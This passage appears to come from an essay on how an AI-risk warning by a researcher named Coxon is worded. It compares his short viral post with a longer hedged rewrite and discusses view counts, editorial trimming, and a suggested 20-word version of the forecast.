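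The rewritten version has 90 words, and the original has 11. Coxon's post containing the original had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. The preview cut the post off partway through, and the same cut would probably remove the review date from the longer version, and perhaps the evidence too. Editors would shorten it further, and Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts that mention uncertainty get less exposure online. The word "us" in the original includes readers among the people who might die, and the longer version omits it.

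The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the date was not the only thing that drew readers. Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views for Coxon's post, apparently the opening one, in which he announced his resignation. A researcher who has just resigned from Anthropic would get some attention for a careful sentence too. The warner could also write the short version instead of leaving it to an editor: "If AI takes over AI research by 2028, I'd put the risk of a billion deaths by 2030 at 10%." At 20 words, it is short enough to quote whole, though it would probably still get fewer views than the original.
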